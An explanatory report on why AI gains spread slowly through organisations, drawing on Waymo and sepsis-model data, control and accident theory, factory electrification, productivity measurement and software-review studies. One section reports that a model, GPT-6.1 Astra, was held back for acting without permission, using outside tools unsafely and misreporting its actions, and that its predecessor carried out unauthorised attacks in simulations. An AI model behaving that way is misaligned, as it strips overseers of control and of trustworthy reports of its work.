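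Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's safety dashboard, by March 2026 its cars had driven 80.6 million such miles in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 51.8 million in Los Angeles, 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with commercial service after Tampa, San Diego and Denver opened on 1 September. Opening three on the same day suggests that much of what the system learned in earlier cities carries over to new ones.

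Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) takes these figures from the state regulator and reports that nearly half of the miles carry no passenger. Even a car that drives reliably can therefore spend much of its time without earning fares.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company reports that over more than 270 million miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths fell by 95% on the same comparison. Waymo's figures to March imply about 3 of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 50. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the rate would be at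 least 84% below the human benchmark.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and the main uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of fault. But the company did the analysis itself, and Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The figures also cover only five of the 13 areas. Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison, because at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

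It took 31 years to get from Navlab's cross-country drive to a service in 13 of the country's nearly 400 metropolitan areas. This shows that a demonstration can be far from a finished product, but it is a poor basis for forecasting AI in general, because much of that time passed before modern machine learning existed. A collision also can't be undone, whereas someone can check a contract drafted by a program before it is used.

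### Epic's sepsis alarm

A tool can also lose accuracy when it moves from one organisation to another. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a figure of 63% across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where guessing would give 50%.

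At the alarm threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alarms for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, but hospitals also differ in their patients, records and treatment habits, and all of these can change together. Another of their studies, covering 24 hospitals, found that total sepsis alarms rose by 43% in the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The pandemic had changed who was in hospital, and the extra alarms added to the work of staff already under strain.

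### Organisations as control systems

An organisation that introduces AI already has to control many variables, including staff, suppliers, customers and equipment. Older research on complex operations offers predictions about what happens when an organisation adds another variable component.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a lower limit on what control requires in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator, such as a thermostat or a manager, tries to keep results steady by choosing a response to each disturbance. If no response produces the same result for two different disturbances, then

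number of possible results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The law of requisite variety implies that a service desk that faces 1,000 kinds of problem with 50 responses will produce at least 20 different results, even if its staff want only one. The desk can reduce that number by adding responses or accepting fewer kinds of problem. Waymo did the latter when it restricted where its cars drove.

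Ashby's law predicts that AI will improve control if it adds more useful responses than new disturbances. A language model can answer far more kinds of request than a fixed script, but its own behaviour varies, and someone has to manage that. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar actions on each run but perform them in different orders. Five actions can occur in 120 orders, and charging a customer before checking the stock creates different problems from charging them afterwards. A supervisor who can only approve or reject the final result has few ways to correct such errors. An operator can use the law to identify a shortage of responses but not to forecast a failure rate, because the law doesn't specify how many disturbances matter in a real operation.

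The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, so a problem in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control-room light made it appear closed. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

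Perrow's theory predicts that AI will make accidents more likely where it connects parts of an operation that used to be separate, or acts faster than people can follow. Safety features can add to the risk because they introduce more interactions. In San Francisco in October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, which is usually the safe thing to do after a collision, but it dragged her about 20 feet. This rare combination of events led California to suspend Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, which stopped its driverless service in the state.

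Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley disputed Perrow's pessimism. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, describes flight operations on aircraft carriers. Carriers are complex, tightly coupled and crewed by young people who rotate frequently, yet serious accidents were rare. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let whoever had the relevant knowledge make decisions, whatever their rank. Carrier crews switched between local discretion and central control as conditions changed. Perrow had argued that complex systems need local discretion and tightly coupled ones need central control, and that no organisation could have both.

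On this view, organisations can add AI to dangerous operations safely if they keep spare capacity, practise for failures and learn from near misses. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses despite an apparently excellent safety record, and judged that the evidence favoured Perrow. Both theories are hard to refute because one side can read a near miss as proof of danger and the other as proof that the safeguards worked.

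The Berkeley research shows that organisations can run complex operations for long periods with few accidents. But the methods it describes need more people and practice than routine work seems to require, so it gives less support to plans for quick savings from AI. A firm that uses AI to cut its spare staff removes one of the conditions that made those operations reliable.

### Supervising a system that rarely fails

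Human supervision, often proposed as the remedy for unreliable AI, tends to get harder as automation improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they couldn't automate. Operators lose skill through lack of practice, yet they need more skill than before because they take over only when something unusual has gone wrong. People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated observers couldn't maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour.

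A reviewer who checks 100 results a day receives ten errors a day if the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and one error every two working weeks if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the reviewer catches 99% of the 90% agent's errors, 0.1% of all results are undetected errors. Suppose the agent then improves to 99%, and the reviewer, who now expects it to be right, catches only half of its errors. Undetected errors rise to 0.5% of all results, five times as many as before, even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors.

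The Uber test car had a human operator whose job was to intervene. The safety board found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the journey, and criticised the company for failing to guard against such complacency. Bainbridge's argument predicts this kind of lapse, but it doesn't rule out all supervision. Organisations can insert known errors to keep reviewers alert, have them practise without the automation, or use automatic checks that don't depend on human attention. Each of these measures reduces the labour the AI saves.

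### A capable model held back

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that an agent can become more capable and harder to supervise at the same time. In late September 2026, the company shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

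The model also reported its actions less accurately, which makes supervision harder because users often rely on an agent's account of its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls model laziness, in which a model gives up before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between that goal and keeping an agent within its authorised scope. An agent that stops at every obstacle finishes little, but some obstacles are restrictions it should respect. A denied request could mean that a server has failed temporarily, or that the user isn't allowed to see the data. The right response depends on the task, the user's permissions and the likely harm,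 so a rule that works for one combination can be wrong for another.

The public evidence about this case is limited to one company's internal tests, as described to the *Wall Street Journal*, and the reports don't state how often the model exceeded its authority. Some independent evidence exists about its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

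These results seem to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that newer models break fewer rules, but that safety analysis used airline tasks with explicit rules and a small set of tools. An agent working for hours with access to outside services faces many more combinations of goals, tools and permissions, too many for its developers to list in advance. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had regressed and to keep refining it.

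## How organisations absorb a new technology

Two firms can buy the same AI system at the same time and get very different value from it. Each firm has to find out where the system helps and then reorganise its work to use it. Cheaper chips don't speed up either task, so the economic gains can grow much more slowly than the technology improves.

### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term for an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. This ability depends mostly on what the organisation already knows, because people learn new things by connecting them to familiar ones. Costa (2026) applies the concept to AI in *The Deployment Wall*.

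Suppose a supplier claims that its AI system reads invoices with 95% accuracy. A firm with experienced data staff will ask which 5% it misreads and know which of its processes can tolerate those errors. Without such staff, a firm can't tell whether the offer is good, so it may buy the wrong system or ignore a useful one.

What a firm learns this year therefore determines what it can learn next year. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer recognises the developments it should respond to. Hiring outsiders only partly solves this, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own customers, records and routines, which newcomers need time to learn.

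Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's usable knowledge of a technology grows by 30% a year. A firm that starts with 10 units of knowledge needs almost nine years to reach 100, and one that starts with 40 needs three and a half. If the technology improves by 50% a year, the share of its potential that each firm can use falls by half in five years. Whenever a firm learns more slowly than the technology improves, its gains from the technology grow only as fast as it learns.

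Costa argues that because any firm can now buy the leading models, differences in results must come from absorptive capacity. But firms also differ in how much of their work the models can do and in how much harm an error does, so a hospital and an advertising agency could get different results even if their staff were equally good at learning.

### Why changing one thing at a time can fail

Complementary changes are changes to work, skills, data and rules without which a technology yields little. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out the economics in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990). Machines that switch quickly between products, for example, are worth more to a manufacturer that also offers a wider range and holds smaller stocks. In general, two practices A and B are complements if

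profit(A and B) − profit(B alone) > profit(A alone) − profit(neither)

In other words, A adds more when B is already in place. For example, an insurer could make three changes: buy an AI system that drafts decisions on claims, let clerks settle small claims without a manager's approval, and move all its records to one format. The figures below are invented.

| Changes made | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
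| None | 100 |
| AI system | 92 |
| Clerks' authority | 95 |
| Common records | 94 |
| AI system and clerks' authority | 93 |
| AI system and common records | 97 |
| Clerks' authority and common records | 96 |
| All three | 125 |

Making only one or two of the three changes loses money. On its own, the AI system lowers profit by 8, because it works from inconsistent records and its drafts wait in a queue for managers. In a firm that has already made the other two changes, the same system raises profit by 29. A pilot project that adds only the AI system will therefore show a loss of 8, and a sensible manager will cancel it.

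*Beyond Computation* (2000), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, describes a maker of medical products that bought flexible machinery. Its workers kept the habits they had learned on the old machines, such as avoiding switches between products. The company gained little until it installed the equipment at a new site, with staff who had never learned those habits.

Managers who know which combination they want can plan for a temporary loss and make the changes together, but often they don't know. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) models a firm that has to search for a good combination. The firm makes N yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on K of the others. The model draws these values at random. The firm changes one choice at a time and keeps the change only if overall performance improves.

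With K = 0, the choices are independent, so the firm never has to undo an improvement and always reaches the best combination. With ten choices and a random start, it needs five changes on average.

With N = 10 and K = 9, changing any one choice alters the value of all ten. The firm gets stuck at any combination that performs better than the ten combinations one change away. Because performance is random, a given combination has a 1/11 chance of being the best of those 11. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so on average about 93 are dead ends, and only one of those is the best overall. With 20 fully interdependent choices, there are about 50,000 dead ends. Step-by-step improvement therefore tends to stop early, at a point that depends on where the firm started.

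Real practices don't interact at random, and firms can copy successful rivals or divide themselves into units that affect one another less. But copying is also harder when choices depend on one another, because a firm that copies nine of ten practices may get none of the benefit.

### Factory electrification

The best-known example of slow absorption is the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used its history to explain why two decades of computing had done so little for measured productivity. Edison developed his carbon-filament lamp in 1879 and his central power stations in 1881, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from those inventions as his own readers were from Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor.

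Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory through rotating shafts, an arrangement Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. Steel or iron shafts, usually three inches thick, hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire room or factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting, and its operators spent much of their time oiling it and tightening belts.

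Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts, belts and floor layout. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement beside the engines they replaced, and one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Owners gained a convenient way to bring in power from a distance, but they kept all the friction and rigidity of the old system. Steam was also still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power.

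In the mid-1890s the engineer H. C. Spaulding complained that manufacturers did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power inside a factory. He proposed dividing machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This "group drive" saved energy because factories could stop a group when nobody needed it. Owners could often add the motors to equipment they already had.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain what it made possible. Without overhead shafts, walls no longer needed bracing, so factories could be lighter and have a single storey. Engineers could place machines in the order in which materials moved through the plant, which greatly reduced carrying back and forth. One department could also shut down for changes while the others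 kept running. To get these benefits, a firm had to redesign its building, layout and jobs together.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | About 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

The productivity columns, from Devine, are indexes in which 1879 equals 100. The electric share grew almost twentyfold in the 1890s, doubling about every two and a third years, close to the pace of Moore's law. Productivity forecasts based on the number of motors would have been badly wrong both from 1899 to 1919 and in the 1920s. In the first period, the electric share rose tenfold, but output per hour grew by only 28%. In the 1920s, the share rose by little more than half, and output per hour grew by 72%.

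David and Wright mainly blame the delay on the cost of abandoning factories that still worked. An owner should replace a working plant only if

running cost of old plant > running cost of new plant + yearly cost of building it

Suppose an old plant costs $90,000 a year to run, and a new one would cost $70,000 a year to run plus $30,000 a year to pay for its construction. Although the new plant is more efficient, replacing the old one would add $10,000 to yearly costs. The owner is better off waiting until the old plant wears out or new ones get cheaper. If plants last forty years, only about one in forty needs replacing each year.

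Electricity also did not become much cheaper in real terms until after 1914–17, as utilities built large central stations and linked them into regional networks. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new factories, about forty years after Edison opened his first power stations.

Electrification was only one cause of the productivity surge. By the early 1920s, mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages had risen 50% to 70% relative to other prices in a decade, so firms had to use labour more efficiently. Ford's assembly line was also spreading in those years. Still, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 manufacturing industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital also rose most in the industries that electrified most. David and Wright conclude that new technology and changes in the labour market reinforced each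 other. Their evidence doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from electricity alone.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse than it is, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains. National statistics count a new factory as investment. But when a firm's staff spend a year redesigning procedures, training and cleaning up data, the statistics count their pay as a cost and usually record no output from the work.

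In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around a new technology. After that, those ten return to production and output per worker is 10% higher.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
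| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the workers produce as much value as before. It jumps by 22% in the third year, when the true rise is 10%. On a chart, the dip and later climb look like a J.

The later figures instead overstate the gain in efficiency. The firm has invested 20 units in its new procedures. If it needs 25% a year to cover financing and the procedures' gradual loss of value, 5 of the 10 extra units are a return on that investment. Because the statistics never recorded the investment, they count all 10 as a gain in efficiency.

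Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they included unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software. They inferred this investment from firms' stock market values, which also reflect the firms' market power and investors' expectations.

The theory can also be used to defend a technology that doesn't work, which would produce the same early dip. Only a later rise can distinguish a useful technology from a failed one. McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for such a rise in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using US Census data on manufacturers. They found that AI lowered productivity and profits in the short run, especially at older firms, and that earlier adopters later grew faster. The growth finding covers only firms that survived, so it may overstate AI's benefits.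 Most of the AI systems studied also predate chatbots.

### Management and AI adoption in Britain

If organisational ability limits the use of AI, well-run firms should adopt it sooner. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, tested this using an official survey of British firms with at least ten employees. The survey scored each firm's management from 0 to 1, using questions on topics such as targets, performance measures, training and promotion. The researchers compared firms' 2020 scores with their use of AI in 2023, allowing for size, age, industry, region and productivity.

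Among the 1,292 firms in the main analysis, a score 0.1 higher was associated with a 2.6-percentage-point higher chance of using AI. A firm one standard deviation above the average score was about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm with the average score, and roughly 32% of such firms used it. The score predicted adoption, but only weakly. Adopters averaged 0.61 and non-adopters 0.59, and all the factors in the model together explained only about 2% of the variation in adoption.

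The use of performance measures and targets predicted AI adoption best. Continuous improvement and employment practices had weaker links to adoption, which could be due to chance. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were about 6 percentage points more likely to use AI, perhaps because people close to the work can see where it would help.

Coyle and colleagues also claim that this pattern is specific to AI. Their main analysis excludes firms that said a technology didn't apply to them, and half of all firms said this about AI. An appendix includes those firms. The last two columns below show how many percentage points the chance of using each technology rises when the management score is 0.1 higher.

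| Technology | Users among firms that use it or could | Main analysis | With "not applicable" firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Robotics | 40% | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.2 | 1.6 |

In the main analysis, which excludes firms that say a technology doesn't apply to them, management matters most for AI. In the wider analysis, it matters more for cloud computing and specialised software than for AI. The main analysis can show little difference between firms in their use of those two technologies, because 93% of the firms it considers already use them. The exclusion also removes some of the behaviour under study. A firm that says AI doesn't apply to it may be right, or it may have failed to recognise a use, which would be a sign of low absorptive capacity.

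The evidence in both versions supports a link between management and AI adoption, and a stronger link for AI than for robots. It doesn't establish that AI requires more from managers than other software does.

These are correlations. Management was measured three years earlier, so AI use is unlikely to have raised the scores, but an ambitious owner could both improve management and buy AI. Coyle and colleagues reply that good firms would then adopt every technology sooner, but in the wider analysis they do. The study also records only whether a firm used AI, so it can't show whether better management led to better results.

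### Remote work as preparation for AI

Schubert (2026) gets closer to a causal answer in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, which examines whether adopting one technology makes a firm quicker to adopt the next. He used American job advertisements to measure how much remote work firms offered in 2021–22 and how often they mentioned generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the year to September 2024.

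Simply comparing AI use at firms with more and less remote work would mislead, because firms that like new technology may adopt both. Schubert therefore looked for a cause of remote work unrelated to a firm's own interest in AI. During the pandemic, firms had to compete for staff with local employers that offered remote work. This pressure was strongest where many local jobs could be done from home, and a firm could respond only if its own jobs could be too. He multiplied these two factors, both measured in 2019, and used the product to predict remote work, controlling for each factor separately.

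By this method, a 10-point rise in the share of remote jobs increased the share of advertisements that mentioned generative AI by 0.4 percentage points across firms, and by 0.7 points across occupations within the same firm. Both increases are large, given that the average firm mentioned generative AI in about 0.1% of its advertisements. The probability that a firm mentioned it at all rose more modestly, by 0.9 points from a base of 3.6%.

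The results show a causal effect only if the local pressure affected AI hiring solely through remote work. Schubert found similar results when he used commuting times instead of competition from other employers, and when he left out San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle. His measure also didn't predict earlier trends in hiring for AI skills. Excluding technology companies halved the effect across firms but barely changed the effect within firms.

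The study gives better evidence of causation than the British survey, but it isn't an experiment, and another explanation is hard to rule out. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that generative AI can help with. A firm with many such jobs, in a city that also has many, might learn about AI faster from its neighbours and recruits even if nobody worked remotely.

Schubert explains the effect with a model in which earlier investment makes the next technology cheaper to adopt:

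cost of adopting AI = capability required − reusable share × existing capability

If AI requires 100 units of capability and a firm has 40, half of them reusable, it must build 80 more. If remote work has added another 30 units, half of them also reusable, it must build only 65. The amount to build can't fall below zero. This formula expresses the idea of absorptive capacity. Consistent with it, remote work led firms to hire more managers and more people with data skills, and firms that already had such skills were more likely to turn a potential use of AI into actual hiring.

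Accumulated skill may explain only part of the effect, though, because frustration with one technology can also speed up adoption of the next. The effect of remote work was more than twice as strong at firms that later ordered staff back to the office as at other firms. Schubert suggests that remote work had gone badly for these firms and that they saw AI as a way to need less of it.

### Whether AI needs less reorganisation

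Generative AI runs on computers that firms already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. An office worker can start using it with a subscription, while a factory owner switching to electricity in 1900 had to buy motors and, eventually, a new building. This raises the question of whether AI can deliver its gains with far less reorganisation than electricity needed.

Factories took forty years to electrify mainly because the old ones were still serviceable. Most offices have no comparable equipment to scrap, which is a strong argument against using forty years as a forecast for AI adoption.

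It is weaker on the organisation of work. The first electric motors were also fairly easy to install, because owners changed nothing else. An assistant that drafts the same reports for the same chain of approvals is much like the motor in the Taftville basement. Easy installation explains why people start using AI quickly, but the larger gains may still depend on changing how work is organised.

Coyle and colleagues found a connection between management and AI adoption in both versions of their analysis, which suggests that ease of use has not removed the need for organisational ability. But their survey took place about a year after ChatGPT's release, and its definition of AI included older systems that take specialists to run. Schubert's measure covers only generative AI, and earlier investment still mattered. However, it misses employees who use a chatbot without any change in their job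 description, and the argument that ease of use removes the need for organisational ability fits them best. Neither study can therefore rule out that argument for individual use. The evidence so far does count against it for organised use, where a firm hires people and assigns work around AI.

Computers offer a closer precedent for the timescale than electric motors. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. They found that the contribution of computers to productivity growth was up to five times as large when measured over five to seven years as over one, and attributed the difference to the organisational changes that firms made in the meantime.

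Firms could adopt AI faster than they adopted the computers of that time, since AI is easier to use and may take over part of the reorganising. But if the reorganisation took five years and METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, the horizon would double 15 times before the work was complete. A firm that starts now has to redesign its work around systems that will be out of date when it finishes, which gives cautious firms a reason to wait.

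## Why speeding up one task does not speed up the whole process

Even in a firm that has reorganised its work, AI will speed up some steps far more than others. The slower steps then take up most of the time, and speeding up the fast ones further saves less and less time.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made this argument about computers in 1967. He pointed out that extra processors help only with the part of a program that can run in parallel. If a fraction f of the total time becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

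speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a team takes ten weeks to release a new version of its software, and coding takes three of those weeks. The other seven go on planning, reviewing, testing and shipping. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.3 weeks and the release takes 7.3, so the whole process is 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the release would still take seven weeks, so faster coding alone can never make the process more than 1.43 times as fast.

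Exponential progress in one step thus speeds up the whole process only up to a limit. If coding speed doubles every year, the first doubling saves 1.5 weeks, the second 0.75 and the third less than 0.4. After four years coding is 16 times as fast, but the whole cycle is only 1.39 times as fast.

The formula assumes that people who finish coding early can start on the next step. If each step has its own staff, the result can be worse. Reviewers who can handle 100 changes a week will approve at most 100, whether the coders send them 110 or 1,000. Delays also grow before the reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random, the average time from submission to approval is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). With a capacity of 100 changes a week, increasing arrivals by about 19%, from 80 to 95, quadruples the average time from a twentieth of a week to a fifth.

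### The O-ring model

Amdahl's law is about time, while the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model is about quality. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and published it in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). In its simplest form,

output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here B is the value of the product if every task goes perfectly, and each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. Ten tasks at 95% quality yield 60% of the full value (0.95^10). Perfecting one of them raises this to only 63% (0.95^9). Errors in the steps of one AI agent's task compound in the same way, but here the tasks belong to different people, machines and departments.

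Under Amdahl's law, a step matters in proportion to the time it takes, so a five-minute safety check hardly matters. In the O-ring model, that check can matter as much as a month of engineering, because a bad check can ruin everything else. Doing more of one task can't make up for doing another badly. If an AI system takes over one of the ten tasks and does it at 80% quality instead of 95%, the expected value falls from about 60% of the maximum to about 50%, however fast the system works.

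Under Amdahl's law, each further speedup of the same step saves less time than the last, whereas in the O-ring model, perfecting a task is worth more when the other tasks are already done well. Raising one of ten tasks from 95% to 100% reliability adds about 3 percentage points to the success rate of the whole process when the other nine are at 95%, and 5 points when they are perfect. A firm whose other work is unreliable therefore gains less from an excellent AI system than a well-run firm does.

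### Weak links and economic growth

Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011). When electricity is unreliable, for example, output falls in every industry that depends on it. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019).

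How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give a formula for the effect. If an input with a share θ in production becomes A times as plentiful and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

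(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The table applies it to an input with a share of 30%, like coding in the example above.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from ten times as much | Gain from an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13× | 1.13× |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.37× | 1.43× |
| 0.75 | 1.69× | 2.9× |
| 1 | 2.0× | No limit |

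Jones uses the elasticity from the second row in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). With that elasticity, fully automating tasks that account for a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − s).

Growth can continue if automation keeps spreading to new tasks. Halving the share of work that people still do, from 70% to 35%, doubles the ceiling from 1.43 to 2.86. If that share kept halving every ten years, the ceiling would rise by about 7% a year. In one version of the model by Aghion and his co-authors, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produces steady growth. The pace of growth then depends on how quickly automation reaches new tasks, and hardly at all on how much better AI gets at tasks it already does well.

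### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software firms adopted AI early and record each stage of their work, so they offer the best test of these models. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that set out to double the output of its several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a twelve-month target for merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds them to the product. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

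The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, active developers wrote an average of 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the early-2025 monthly average of 21.2. Some of that rise had causes other than AI, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. By this measure, output was 1.46 times as high at April 2026 levels of use. Only about 12% of this increase came when a developer first used AI, and the rest came with accumulated use.

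Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The way the company reviewed code also changed.

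| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose about 1.7-fold, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment doubled. Careful review therefore grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers.

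The extra code reached the product, as developers still merged 85% of their pull requests at the end, down slightly from 91%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose 1.4-fold per developer with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts made up a smaller share. He and colleagues see no sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts don't capture every defect or the work of maintaining the code later.

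Queues lengthened, as the models predict. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests with written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent time peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mainly because fewer of them got careful human review.

### From code to software that people use

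A merged pull request still isn't a product that anyone uses. Demirer and colleagues measured the later stages using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same year would have been misleading because some non-adopters were probably using AI privately.

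The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes. The last column gives the sum of the three effects.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Combined multiple |
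|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. Without them, commits rose by about 145%, which is still much more than releases.

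People tend to be most active when they take up a new tool, which could inflate all these effects. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, far below the 109% for supervised agents.

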